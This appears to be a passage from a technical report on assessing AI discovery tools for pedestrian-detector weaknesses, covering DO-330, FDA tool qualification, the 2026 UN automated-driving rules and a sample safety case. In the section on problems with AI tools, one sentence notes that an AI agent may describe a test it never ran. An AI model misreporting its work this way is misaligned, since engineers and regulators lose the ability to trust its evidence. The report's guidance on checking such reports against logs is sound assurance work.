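Real failures provide a useful second test. The manufacturer can run the tool on an old version of the detector and check whether it finds weaknesses that engineers found on the road and have since repaired. This test may also overstate the tool's ability, because failures that test drivers noticed are probably easier to find than average. If the tool contains a language model, the model's training data may also have included reports of the failure. For example, finding trouble with school buses is weaker evidence of the tool's ability if the training data included news of the Waymo recall. Both kinds of test therefore probably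 overestimate how many unknown weaknesses a tool would find.

### Problems specific to AI tools

A language model usually generates text partly at random, so two runs with the same prompt can produce different lists of hazards. Repeating the search can help. If each run had a 36% chance of finding a hazard, independently of the others, five runs would find it 89% of the time. But a model that has not learned to associate bicycles with hidden legs will probably miss that hazard in all five. Engineers should therefore fix the number of runs in advance and measure the detection rate of the whole procedure, instead of calculating it from the rate for a single run.

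A provider may change a hosted model without changing its name, so a detection rate measured last month may no longer apply. Siemens rejects claims that a certificate covers all future versions of a tool and recommends at least reviewing the reasons for the original rating. For a discovery tool, engineers can fix the model version in the contract or run a model on their own computers, and repeat the planted tests after every change. They need some new planted cases each time, because developers who tune the tool on the old ones will make it good at finding those in particular.

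A tool can find the right images and describe them wrongly. Domino's description matched the name of the planted slice exactly in only 35% of tests, according to Stanford AI Lab, although some other descriptions may have meant the same thing in different words. In an experiment by Bansal et al. (2021), cited in Tan's *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Engineers should test machine-written descriptions on other images, as Johnson and colleagues did with the students' descriptions. An agent may also describe a test it never ran, so the evidence should come from the simulator's log.

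Like an image generator, a discovery tool may share the detector's weaknesses. Adding a second AI tool helps less than it seems to. If two tools each find 80% of hazards and their misses are independent, together they miss 4%. But if the second tool finds only half of the hazards the first one missed, together they miss 10%.

Different models are likely to share blind spots. Kim et al. (2025), whom Tan cites, compared more than 350 language models and found that their errors were substantially correlated. The larger, more accurate models shared many errors even when they came from different companies. Tan concludes that the reliability of agreement between models has to be measured. A lidar recording, a thermal camera or a person who checks the unflagged images is more likely to reveal a blind spot than another model trained on web photographs.

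### What an auditor needs to repeat a finding

| Record | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Versions of the detector, its thresholds and its tracker | Run the same system again |
| Versions of every model in the tool, with prompts, settings and random seeds | Repeat the search |
| The search space and everything engineers excluded from it | See what an empty report covers |
| Every condition or group the tool examined, including rejected ones | Correct for the number of tests |
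| Original, generated and discarded images, or scenario files with the simulator version | Replay the failure and look for real failures among the discards |
| The detector's boxes and scores for each image | Recalculate the miss rates without the tool |
| The pass mark and sample size, with the date on which engineers fixed them | Check that nobody changed them after seeing the results |
| Reviewers' names, decisions and reasons | Question the people who accepted or rejected a finding |
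| Runs that crashed or reached the time limit | Distinguish a clean detector from a broken search |

To replay a failure, the auditor passes the saved image through the saved detector and should get the same boxes, apart from tiny rounding differences. This works even if the provider has withdrawn the language model that suggested the image. A report that lists no failures is harder to check, because the search itself is the evidence. If nobody can run the language model any more, the auditor has to rely on the logs and planted tests from the original search.

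Tan proposes a similar record for each piece of engineering work that involves AI. It includes the requirement, a version of it that a program can check, the rule for accepting the result, the evidence for that rule, and what happens if the result isn't acceptable. Tan distinguishes between whether the check is correct and whether it is faithful to the requirement. A program can correctly confirm that the detector found someone in three consecutive frames and still miss a failure like the one in Tempe, where the software detected the woman but misclassified her.

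Tan tried the scheme on the structural analysis of a wing spar. An AI-written design program passed all 23 automatic checks, and the calculated stresses looked good. But some of the stresses lacked the required evidence that a finer calculation grid would give the same answer, so they went to an engineer instead of passing automatically. A manufacturer should treat an empty report from a discovery tool with no measured detection rate the same way, by recording the question as open rather than as a pass.

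### Aviation: DO-330

Aviation has had a separate standard for tool qualification since 2011, when the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE published DO-330, also known as ED-215. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, explains that a tool needs qualification if it achieves an objective of the airborne software standard, DO-178C, and nobody verifies its output. This distinction matters for a discovery tool because engineers can verify a hazard it reports, but an empty report contains no finding to verify.

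The tool qualification level (TQL) runs from 1, the strictest, to 5. It depends on the criticality of the aircraft software, from A (highest) to D, and on three criteria, which LDRA's *DO 330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing* sets out:

| What the tool does | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the airborne software and could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
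| It could fail to detect an error, and its output justifies omitting other verification or development work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| It could only fail to detect an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

By analogy, a program that searches for failures alongside all the usual tests would be at TQL-5. If developers used its failure to find any problems to justify dropping some of those tests, the program would move to TQL-4 for the most critical software. A tool that generates images for training the detector is closest to the top row, although its images only influence the product and don't become part of it.

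According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a company can reuse a qualified tool without requalification only if its qualification level, life-cycle data, operating environment, operating requirements and version are all unchanged. If the tool has changed, engineers analyse which parts of the old qualification still hold, and the applicant must prove that the new context is equivalent. A hosted language model that changes every few months would fit badly into this scheme.

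DO-330 would also be hard to apply because nobody can test the requirement that a discovery tool "finds all perception hazards". Engineers can write exact requirements for a tool that measures which lines of code the tests have executed, because there is a correct answer for every program. A testable requirement for a discovery tool would be narrower, such as "finds at least 90% of planted weaknesses of these kinds, each with a miss rate of at least 25% and 40 or more pictures".

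DO-330 is still in use. According to Tan's paper of October 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration still recognises it on the basis of *AC 20-115D* (2017), the agency's guidance on DO-178C. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has matching text in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*. DO-330's developers also meant it for use outside aviation, according to AdaCore, another tool company, so a carmaker could use it. A newer aviation standard, ED-324/ARP6983, deals with machine-learned components of a product and was still a draft in October.

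### Medicine: qualified tools and credible simulations

*A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework* (2021) explains that in aviation and the car industry, the company that uses a tool is responsible for qualifying it for its own application. The supplier can help with a kit of test reports, requirements and instructions. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can instead review a tool once and then accept its use by any manufacturer.

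FDA's *Qualification of Medical Device Development Tools* (2023) describes a voluntary programme for qualifying these tools. The developer first submits a proposal with a context of use, which states what the tool measures, who uses it, at what stage of development and within what limits. The proposal must also include performance criteria and their acceptable values. Once FDA accepts the proposal, the developer collects and submits the evidence. FDA considers how accurate and reproducible the results are, how likely the tool is to give a false negative, and how serious a wrong decision would be. If FDA qualifies the tool, it publishes a summary of the evidence and the limitations. It can re-evaluate the decision if the basis for it changes.

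A discovery tool's false negatives are the hazards it misses, so planted failures would fit naturally into such an application. The guidance names standardised tools for verifying device algorithms as a possible use. But FDA's *Medical Device Development Tools (MDDT)* listed only 21 qualified tools by early 2026, the latest from 3 February, and none appears to search for an AI model's failures. Many are patient questionnaires. The closest is probably a database of lethal heart rhythms from the University of California San Francisco, but it is not a search program. In 2022, however, FDA and the National Institutes of Health invited small businesses to develop software for evaluating AI devices in cancer care.

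A separate FDA guidance deals with the credibility of simulations. The first of its nine steps is to pose a question about the real world. *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (Pathmanathan, 2024) recommends a narrower question than "Is the device safe?" For the pedestrian detector, a suitable question would be whether the car, travelling at up to 50 km/h, stops for an adult pushing a bicycle at dusk. The manufacturer then states what part the simulation plays in answering the question and assesses the harm a wrong answer could cause. It plans the evidence, explains beforehand why that evidence would be enough, and judges afterwards whether it was.

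FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, final since November 2023, covers only models built on physics or other first principles. Pathmanathan lists standalone machine-learning models as out of scope and says the guidance covers only the first-principles parts of a hybrid model. By analogy, a carmaker could use the guidance's nine steps for the light and braking calculations in a game engine, but not for a learned world model or a language model that proposes scenarios.

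Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that FDA's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include finishing its January 2025 draft guidance on the life cycle of AI-enabled devices and drafting advice on generative AI. Neither item is specifically about discovery tools.

The most useful idea for carmakers is the context of use, because it forces a manufacturer to say what an empty report covers. For the pedestrian detector, the statement might read:

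The tool searches labelled camera images for conditions of weather, light and clothing in which this detector version misses pedestrians. It found 59 of 61 planted weaknesses, each with a miss rate of at least 25% and at least 40 images. If the tool reports no weaknesses, engineers may give these conditions a lower priority on the test track, but may not omit them. The result does not cover partly hidden pedestrians, milder weaknesses, or other versions of the tool's language model.

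## Getting the findings accepted in vehicle approval

A manufacturer that has found and repaired weaknesses still has to convince someone outside the company. Who that is, and whether they can keep the vehicle off the road, depends on the country and on how much of the driving the vehicle does.

### Standards, type approval and self-certification

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are voluntary standards. A manufacturer may hire an assessor to check a product against them, but the assessor can't forbid its sale. The standards matter more when a customer writes them into a contract or a regulator accepts compliance with them as evidence.

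The EU, Britain, Japan and many other countries legally require type approval before a vehicle can be sold. The manufacturer submits a vehicle type to an approval authority, which examines it with the help of a testing organisation it appoints, called a technical service. Countries that have joined a 1958 UN agreement recognise one another's approvals, so one approval can allow sales in many countries.

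The US relies on self-certification, in which a manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet the federal safety standards and can then sell them without prior approval. NHTSA can test the vehicles afterwards, investigate and require a recall. A European authority can therefore ask about people pushing bicycles before the manufacturer sells any cars, while NHTSA can usually do so only after sales begin.

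The new UN rules apply to automated driving systems, which do all of the driving while they are active. The detector in the running example feeds an emergency brake in a car with a driver, and a separate rule, UN Regulation No. 152, covers such brakes. Suppose instead that the manufacturer puts the same detector into a driverless taxi that travels at up to 50 km/h. Nobody on board can brake for a pedestrian the detector misses, so controllability is C3, the worst class, and the hazard reaches ASIL D.

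### The two UN rules of June 2026

In June 2026, WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle rules, approved two regulations on automated driving with the same technical requirements. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under the 1958 agreement and is for countries that use type approval. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the US, Canada and China.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | GTR No. 26 |
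|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Countries can object until 30 January 2027 | In the UN's Global Registry since 24 June 2026 |
| Effect on a manufacturer | It can apply for approval once the regulation is in force | None until a country brings the text into its own law |

The United Nations (2026) notified its members of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months, and it enters into force the same day it is adopted. A country that objects, or gives notice that it won't apply the regulation from that date, will not be bound by it when it enters into force. The notification still labels the text a draft and puts the number 185 in square brackets, although committee papers already use the number as if it were settled.

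News reports gave different dates for the rules' entry into force. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave January 2027, which fits the notification. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said they were expected to take effect about a month after the June vote. No manufacturer can hold an approval under Regulation No. 185 yet.

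Twelve parties, including China, the EU, Japan, Britain and the US, voted for the GTR and three abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry in a public register of vehicle rules and working papers. A vote in favour doesn't change national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party is expected to start a process for adopting some or all of the text. A party that decides it can't do so sends WP.29 a written explanation.

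### What the rules require

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's management system, safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft GTR, also notes that the draft sets no single performance figure. A manufacturer therefore has to propose and defend its own limit on, for example, how many pedestrians its detector may miss at dusk.

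The middle column of the table lists requirements that UN News and GlobalAutoRegs summarise. The right-hand column is inference, because the requirements concern evidence of safety in general and don't depend on whether a person or a program first found a weakness.

| Part | Requirement | Likely meaning for findings from an AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case | Show that the system can do the whole driving task without unreasonable risk | A confirmed weakness needs a repair, a restriction or a reason why the risk is acceptable |
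| Safety management system | Run an audited system that covers the whole life of the product | The auditor can ask who chooses what to search and who may close a finding |
| Test environments | Test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that the test environments are credible | A failure in simulation needs support from a track or road test |
| In-service monitoring | Monitor the vehicles continuously and report on their performance | A new kind of failure on the road should lead to a new search |

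#### The human benchmark

UN News reports that an automated vehicle has to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs, draft guidance treats the "competent and careful" driver as a general concept and asks manufacturers to explain how they define and apply it. How the concept applies to the bicycle is therefore open to argument. A manufacturer that compares only reaction times at the same speed has picked an easy benchmark, because a careful driver slows down at dusk when the road ahead is hard to see.

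#### Simulators and other software

GlobalAutoRegs reports that a late amendment to the GTR requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of every simulation toolchain. The new ISO/PAS 34506 scheme could help them do so. A program that searches for crashes in a simulator would probably count as part of the toolchain. It is less clear whether the requirement covers a program that sorts photographs into groups, or a language model that suggests what to test. A manufacturer that relies on either one to decide what not to test should document it in the same way, because the effect on safety is the same.

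#### Monitoring has a blind spot too

In October, the European Commission presented research on indicators that could warn of danger before anyone is hurt. The research used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large US study of ordinary drivers. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, and time to collision with an AUC of 0.832. However, a car can calculate its time to collision with a pedestrian only if it has detected the pedestrian. If it passes within half a metre of someone it did not detect, its records may show an uneventful trip. Monitoring perception therefore requires another source of information, such as people who review random recordings, a second sensor or complaints from the public.

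#### Loose ends in the text

According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain has already listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that lack instructions for assessing them, as well as assessment instructions that don't correspond to any requirement. Two authorities could therefore ask for different evidence about the same detector, even though other countries would have to recognise either approval. A workshop on applying the rules met for the first time on 15 October, and a new drafting group is to propose amendments by January 2029.

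That group will also consider end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to driving decisions. Japan has pointed out that it is hard to see why such a system made a decision, to reproduce that decision and to find the cause of an accident. These systems also raise a problem for the methods in the earlier sections, because an end-to-end model may draw no boxes around pedestrians. Engineers then can't count missed pedestrians and have to search for dangerous driving instead.

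### Draft guidance on coverage and missing scenarios

A guidance document is meant to help manufacturers and authorities interpret both rules the same way. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, it creates no requirements, and its examples are neither complete nor compulsory. In September, the responsible working party sent a revised draft to WP.29 for discussion in November and possible adoption in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026)).

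#### Four ways to look at coverage

One passage concerns how well a manufacturer's tests cover the situations its vehicle will meet. In April the European Commission proposed judging this by four items and the connections between them (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026)). The examples here are for the taxi:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Operational environment | Dusk, light fog, a wet street |
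| Behavioural competency | Recognising a pedestrian and stopping in time |
| Type of scenario | Someone crosses from the right, away from a crosswalk |
| Rules of the road | Giving way wherever the law requires it |

According to a footnote, no single item can document coverage well. This is good advice, because a manufacturer could test every kind of weather using only pedestrians in plain clothes at crosswalks. The mention of connections matters even more, because testers could have completed separate checklists for clothing and lighting and still missed the Honda Accord's failure with high-visibility clothing at night.

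All four items still depend on lists that people write, and reflective strips might appear on none of them. If a discovery tool finds that covered legs cause misses, the manufacturer can add covered legs to its list of conditions and test them in every environment. Regulators are also still developing their own lists. The draft regulation describes animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, but when an expert proposed adding animals to the definition of road users, others asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects.

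The proposal doesn't specify how many tests are enough. The Commission has drafted guidance on a different requirement, which covers tests of how the system responds when it has to hand over or stop. The draft removes the references to statistical methods for choosing a sample size and encourages manufacturers to justify the number of scenarios themselves (GlobalAutoRegs). If authorities treated perception in the same way, a manufacturer could claim that 20 crossings without a failure are sufficient. That result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, so an assessor should ask for this upper limit even if the guidance doesn't require it.

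#### SAE's proposal

SAE International, an engineering society that writes vehicle standards, proposed in April that assessors should be able to name situations missing from a manufacturer's evidence and request more tests. Under the conditions given by GlobalAutoRegs, the assessor and manufacturer would agree on the test protocols. The assessor could vary the starting conditions, the range of parameters or the assumed environment, both inside the operational design domain (ODD) and at its edge, and could consider what the vehicle does as it leaves the ODD. The variations would have to be reasonable and possible with the manufacturer's test tools.

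A companion proposal separates this from confirmatory testing, in which the assessor checks that the manufacturer's results are accurate (GlobalAutoRegs). The difference matters for hazards that nobody has looked for. A manufacturer that tested only at noon could report its results accurately and pass every confirmatory test, because repeating a test doesn't show what the test plan omitted.

The condition about test tools is the weak point, because a manufacturer whose simulator can't render reflective strips might argue that a request for them goes beyond what its tools can do. The assessor should then be able to ask for a track test. GlobalAutoRegs doesn't record whether the drafters accepted either of SAE's texts.

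GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a later proposal, covers what happens when an assessor's test appears to show that the vehicle breaks a requirement. The manufacturer repeats the test. If it gets the same result, it develops a remedy and provides evidence that the remedy works. If not, the two sides discuss the difference and agree on what to do next. For perception tests, the manufacturer and assessor should agree beforehand how many repeats to run, because a detector that fails in 18% of crossings would pass a single repeat 82% of the time.

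### The UN group on AI in vehicles

In March 2025, WP.29 decided to set up a separate group on AI, as Britain and Germany had suggested. The group's first full draft of a reference document, from May 2026, sorts the risks of AI into six categories: the whole system, its specification, the model and its training, data, verification and validation, and operation (GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Insufficient test coverage is one of the verification risks. For each risk, the draft lists examples of practices from standards, research and regulations.

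The group has since begun to restructure the document and plans to submit it to WP.29 in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The document will be a reference work and won't bind manufacturers. When WP.29 discussed creating the group, the EU insisted that the group's results should leave countries free to write binding requirements later.

#### Modes of use and "AI-based automated audit"

Members are now submitting change requests, several of which matter for discovery tools. One would classify AI under the draft's three modes of use by its role in a particular activity, so that the same model could fall under different modes at different stages (GlobalAutoRegs). A vision-language model might describe the street for the taxi's driving software and also tag test images for the engineers. An error in describing the street could directly cause a crash, while a wrong tag could hide a weakness.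 The tool confidence levels of ISO 26262 similarly depend on how engineers use a tool.

Another request would add "AI-based automated audit" to the document as a candidate for its illustrative practices. This probably means using AI to check data sets rather than a manufacturer's safety case, because it appears alongside digital watermarking and the rest of the request is also about data. The request covers nine properties of data from ISO/PAS 8800, such as accuracy and completeness, and regular checks for drift between a model and the data it receives in use.

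GlobalAutoRegs lists neither a proposer nor a decision for the request. The group's form allows a request to be accepted, accepted with changes, deferred, rejected or withdrawn. Small drafting groups have been rewriting Section 4, the risk management section that the request would change (GlobalAutoRegs). A manufacturer that cited the phrase as official support for its discovery tool would be relying on one line in an undecided request to amend a non-binding draft.

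A third request, which would probably be more useful in practice, is to list two ISO standards as sources of evidence about AI systems, one for assessing scenario coverage and one for generating test cases. A fourth is to make the depth of the work depend on the risk, so that a pedestrian detector would receive more scrutiny than software with little effect on safety.

#### The Dutch proposal

In October the Netherlands proposed an AI management system, which would regulate how a company handles data, develops and tests models, controls changes to them and monitors them in use. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this would avoid special test procedures for AI products and new approvals after model updates.

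Approving every update separately could delay repairs, including the one for the bicycle. But an update can also introduce a hazard, as the Waymo recall over school buses showed. If authorities stop approving updates one by one, the audit has to establish that, before each release, the company retests old findings and searches for new hazards. An auditor could pick a past update at random and ask for its search records.

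### European, British and American approaches

| | EU | Britain | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | Regulation 2022/1426 | Automated Vehicles Act 2024, besides type approval | Federal standards, with voluntary guidance on automated driving |
| Who decides before use | A national approval authority | The approval authority, and a minister who authorises self-driving | The manufacturer |
| Benchmark | A manually driven vehicle in comparable situations | A careful and competent human driver | No general benchmark for automated driving |

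#### The EU

The EU had binding rules for driverless vehicles four years before the UN. As first published, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that carry people or goods in a predefined area, vehicles that travel a fixed route between two points, and automated valet parking. The taxi would qualify if it stayed within a defined part of a city. The European Commission has since amended the regulation, most recently in a version dated 24 March 2026.

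The 2022 text comes closest to covering perception hazards. It defines operational safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from causes that include false or missed detections, fog, rain, shadows and sunlight. Its critical scenarios include heavy rain and low sun that dazzles a camera. The manufacturer must describe how it selected its scenarios and which methods and tools it used. If a discovery tool helped select the scenarios, it belongs in that description, although the listed headings don't mention AI.

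The definition of unreasonable risk is harder to apply. It refers to an "overall level of risk" that is higher than for a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Suppose the taxi causes 30% fewer severe injuries than human drivers in total, but three times as many among people pushing bicycles. The taxi passes if the definition is read as covering only the total, but fails if it is read as covering each situation, because human drivers do better when people cross with bicycles. Reading it as covering each situation gives a manufacturer a much stronger reason to search for weaknesses that affect small groups, and it protects people whose higher risk an average would hide.

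Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, criticises the EU approach of testing the whole vehicle's behaviour in scenarios, limiting where it may drive and monitoring it after approval. Eriksson argues that these measures leave the uncertainty unresolved and turn the public into subjects of a continuing experiment. Uncertainty does remain, since nobody can drive far enough before release to rule out rare failures. But the criticism doesn't apply equally to every hazard. A manufacturer could find the trouble with bicycles from 40 existing pictures and confirm it with a few hundred more, so there is no good reason to leave that discovery to the public.

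#### Britain

Britain belongs to the 1958 agreement and voted for the GTR. In *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, Gardner (2026) expects the UN rules to help bring automated vehicles to British roads. Under the Automated Vehicles Act, a vehicle needs government authorisation as well as type approval before it can drive itself, and a named company becomes responsible for how it drives. The Act makes it a criminal offence for companies to give false or misleading safety information and, in some circumstances, to withhold safety information. This could matter a great deal for discovery tools, because a prosecutor would look for records of weaknesses that were confirmed but not reported.

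#### The US

On 31 July 2026, NHTSA opened a docket for public comments on updating its voluntary guidance for automated driving. Comments are due by 31 July 2027, though NHTSA may extend the period. It plans to publish drafts chapter by chapter and then combine them. GlobalAutoRegs lists possible chapters on safety cases, safety management systems, work zones, and verification with advanced testing methods. If NHTSA writes the verification chapter, it would be the natural place for advice on discovery tools.

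In the United States, companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance within five days of learning about them, and other crashes of automated vehicles once a month (NHTSA). This rule covers only crashes, so it doesn't require manufacturers to report weaknesses that a search reveals before release.

### A safety-case fragment for the bicycle

A safety case consists of claims, the arguments for them and the evidence behind the arguments. The fragment here covers one hazard of the taxi, with invented figures from the earlier sections. The manufacturer expects 20 dangerous encounters with people pushing bicycles at dusk per billion kilometres, and estimates that 30% of crashes would cause a severe injury. It sets a limit of 0.2 severe injuries per billion kilometres. The largest acceptable share of encounters that end in a crash is then

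0.2 / (20 × 0.3) = 3.3%

By the rule of three, it takes about 90 crossings without a crash (3 / 0.033) to show with 95% confidence that the crash rate is at most 0.033 per crossing. The engineers set the number of crossings before the retest.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | At up to 50 km/h, the taxi causes at most 0.2 severe injuries per billion km among adults pushing bicycles across the road at dusk |
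| Argument | The claim holds if at most 3.3% of dangerous encounters end in a crash and the estimates of exposure and injury are right |
| Finding | The detector missed 5 of 40 people in the test set and 36 of 200 in new pictures; edited pictures suggest that covered legs are the cause |
| Repair | The manufacturer retrained the detector on more pictures of people with bicycles |
| Retest | The new version missed 6 of another 200 people; the taxi completed 90 crossings with a dummy without a crash; no other group became clearly worse |
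| Remaining doubt | The exposure is an estimate, a dummy moves differently from a person, and nobody has retested other objects that cover the legs |

The exposure estimate is the weakest number. If there are 60 dangerous encounters per billion kilometres instead of 20, the same 90 crossings support a limit of 0.6 severe injuries, three times what the claim allows. The manufacturer would then need about 270 clean crossings in total to support the original claim. It could run the additional crossings immediately if it can afford the track time, or launch with a lower speed limit at dusk until its cars have measured the exposure.

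The 90 crossings must also differ from one another. The manufacturer could spread them over several evenings, speeds, types of bicycle and walking speeds, and choose the combinations at random.

The last and most serious doubt is that the repair and the retest involved only bicycles, although the suspected cause is covered legs. The detector may have learned to recognise a person beside a bicycle and still miss one behind a low wall. Under SAE's proposal, an assessor who noticed this could name the missing scenario and ask for tests with walls. If the taxi failed them, the claim about bicycles could still be true, but the manufacturer couldn't claim that the taxi as a whole was free of unreasonable risk.

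This evidence depends very little on the program that first flagged the 40 pictures. If the manufacturer also claimed in the fragment that the detector had no further weaknesses of this kind, because a search had found none, it would have to add the tool's detection rate for partly hidden people. The tool described in the previous section had no valid result for partly hidden people.

### For and against accepting AI findings

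The best argument for accepting findings from AI tools is that an authority can verify them without trusting the tools. A hazard is equally dangerous whether an engineer or a language model identified it. The EU's critical scenarios include conditions with an exceptionally low probability. Few test drives would encounter these conditions, so refusing to consider machine-generated cases would leave assessors with only the common ones. A record of the search also gives assessors a starting point for identifying what it didn't cover.

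The arguments against accepting these reports in vehicle approval are stronger, and they concern reports that list no hazards. The manufacturer chooses the tool, the data, the settings and when to stop, so a favourable result may reflect those choices.

#### Independence

If an outside technical service runs a similar language model over the same images, its report may repeat the first one's omissions. It would help more if the technical service kept its own test material. It could plant weaknesses in a copy of the detector without revealing which ones, or keep a set of real pictures that the manufacturer has never seen. This costs more than reading a report, and a small authority might have to share the material with others. The material would also lose its value once manufacturers learned what was in it.

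#### Disclosure

Manufacturers have understandable reasons to keep findings confidential. A published list could show competitors how a system works, and an injured person's lawyer could use it as proof that the company knew about a danger. These are reasons to limit publication, but not to withhold findings from the approval authority, which can inspect them in confidence.

Approval is more complicated when suppliers are involved. Britain and its approval authority have examined whether a company could get approval for an automated driving system separately from the vehicle. Their paper lists independent audits and fewer repeated assessments as benefits, and withheld information and unclear legal responsibility as problems (GlobalAutoRegs). A supplier might know that its detector performs poorly when people's legs are covered, while the carmaker, which decides how fast the car drives at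 dusk, does not. The contract should therefore require the supplier to tell the carmaker about confirmed weaknesses as well as test scores.

#### The incentive not to search

The rules could also discourage searching. Suppose that two manufacturers use detectors with 30 weaknesses each. One searches with a tool that finds 90% of them, and the other uses a tool that finds 36%:

| | Thorough search | Weak search |
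|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses in the file | 27 | 11 |
| Weaknesses left after repairing everything found | 3 | 19 |

An assessor who preferred the shorter file would favor the more dangerous car. The manufacturer that searched thoroughly also pays for 16 more repairs, risks a later launch and creates more documents that a court might see. If it can't finish every repair in time, its file will list unrepaired hazards, while its competitor's will look complete.

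Authorities can reduce this incentive by asking every applicant what it searched, how many planted weaknesses its tool found, and what it did about each real weakness. A short list of findings would then count in a manufacturer's favour only if the tool had a high detection rate. Requesting missing scenarios would also help, because a manufacturer that skipped the search would face more of these requests late in the process, when delays are most expensive. After release, an authority that learns of a new failure could ask whether a reasonable search would have found it, and treat a missing search as a fault in the safety management system.
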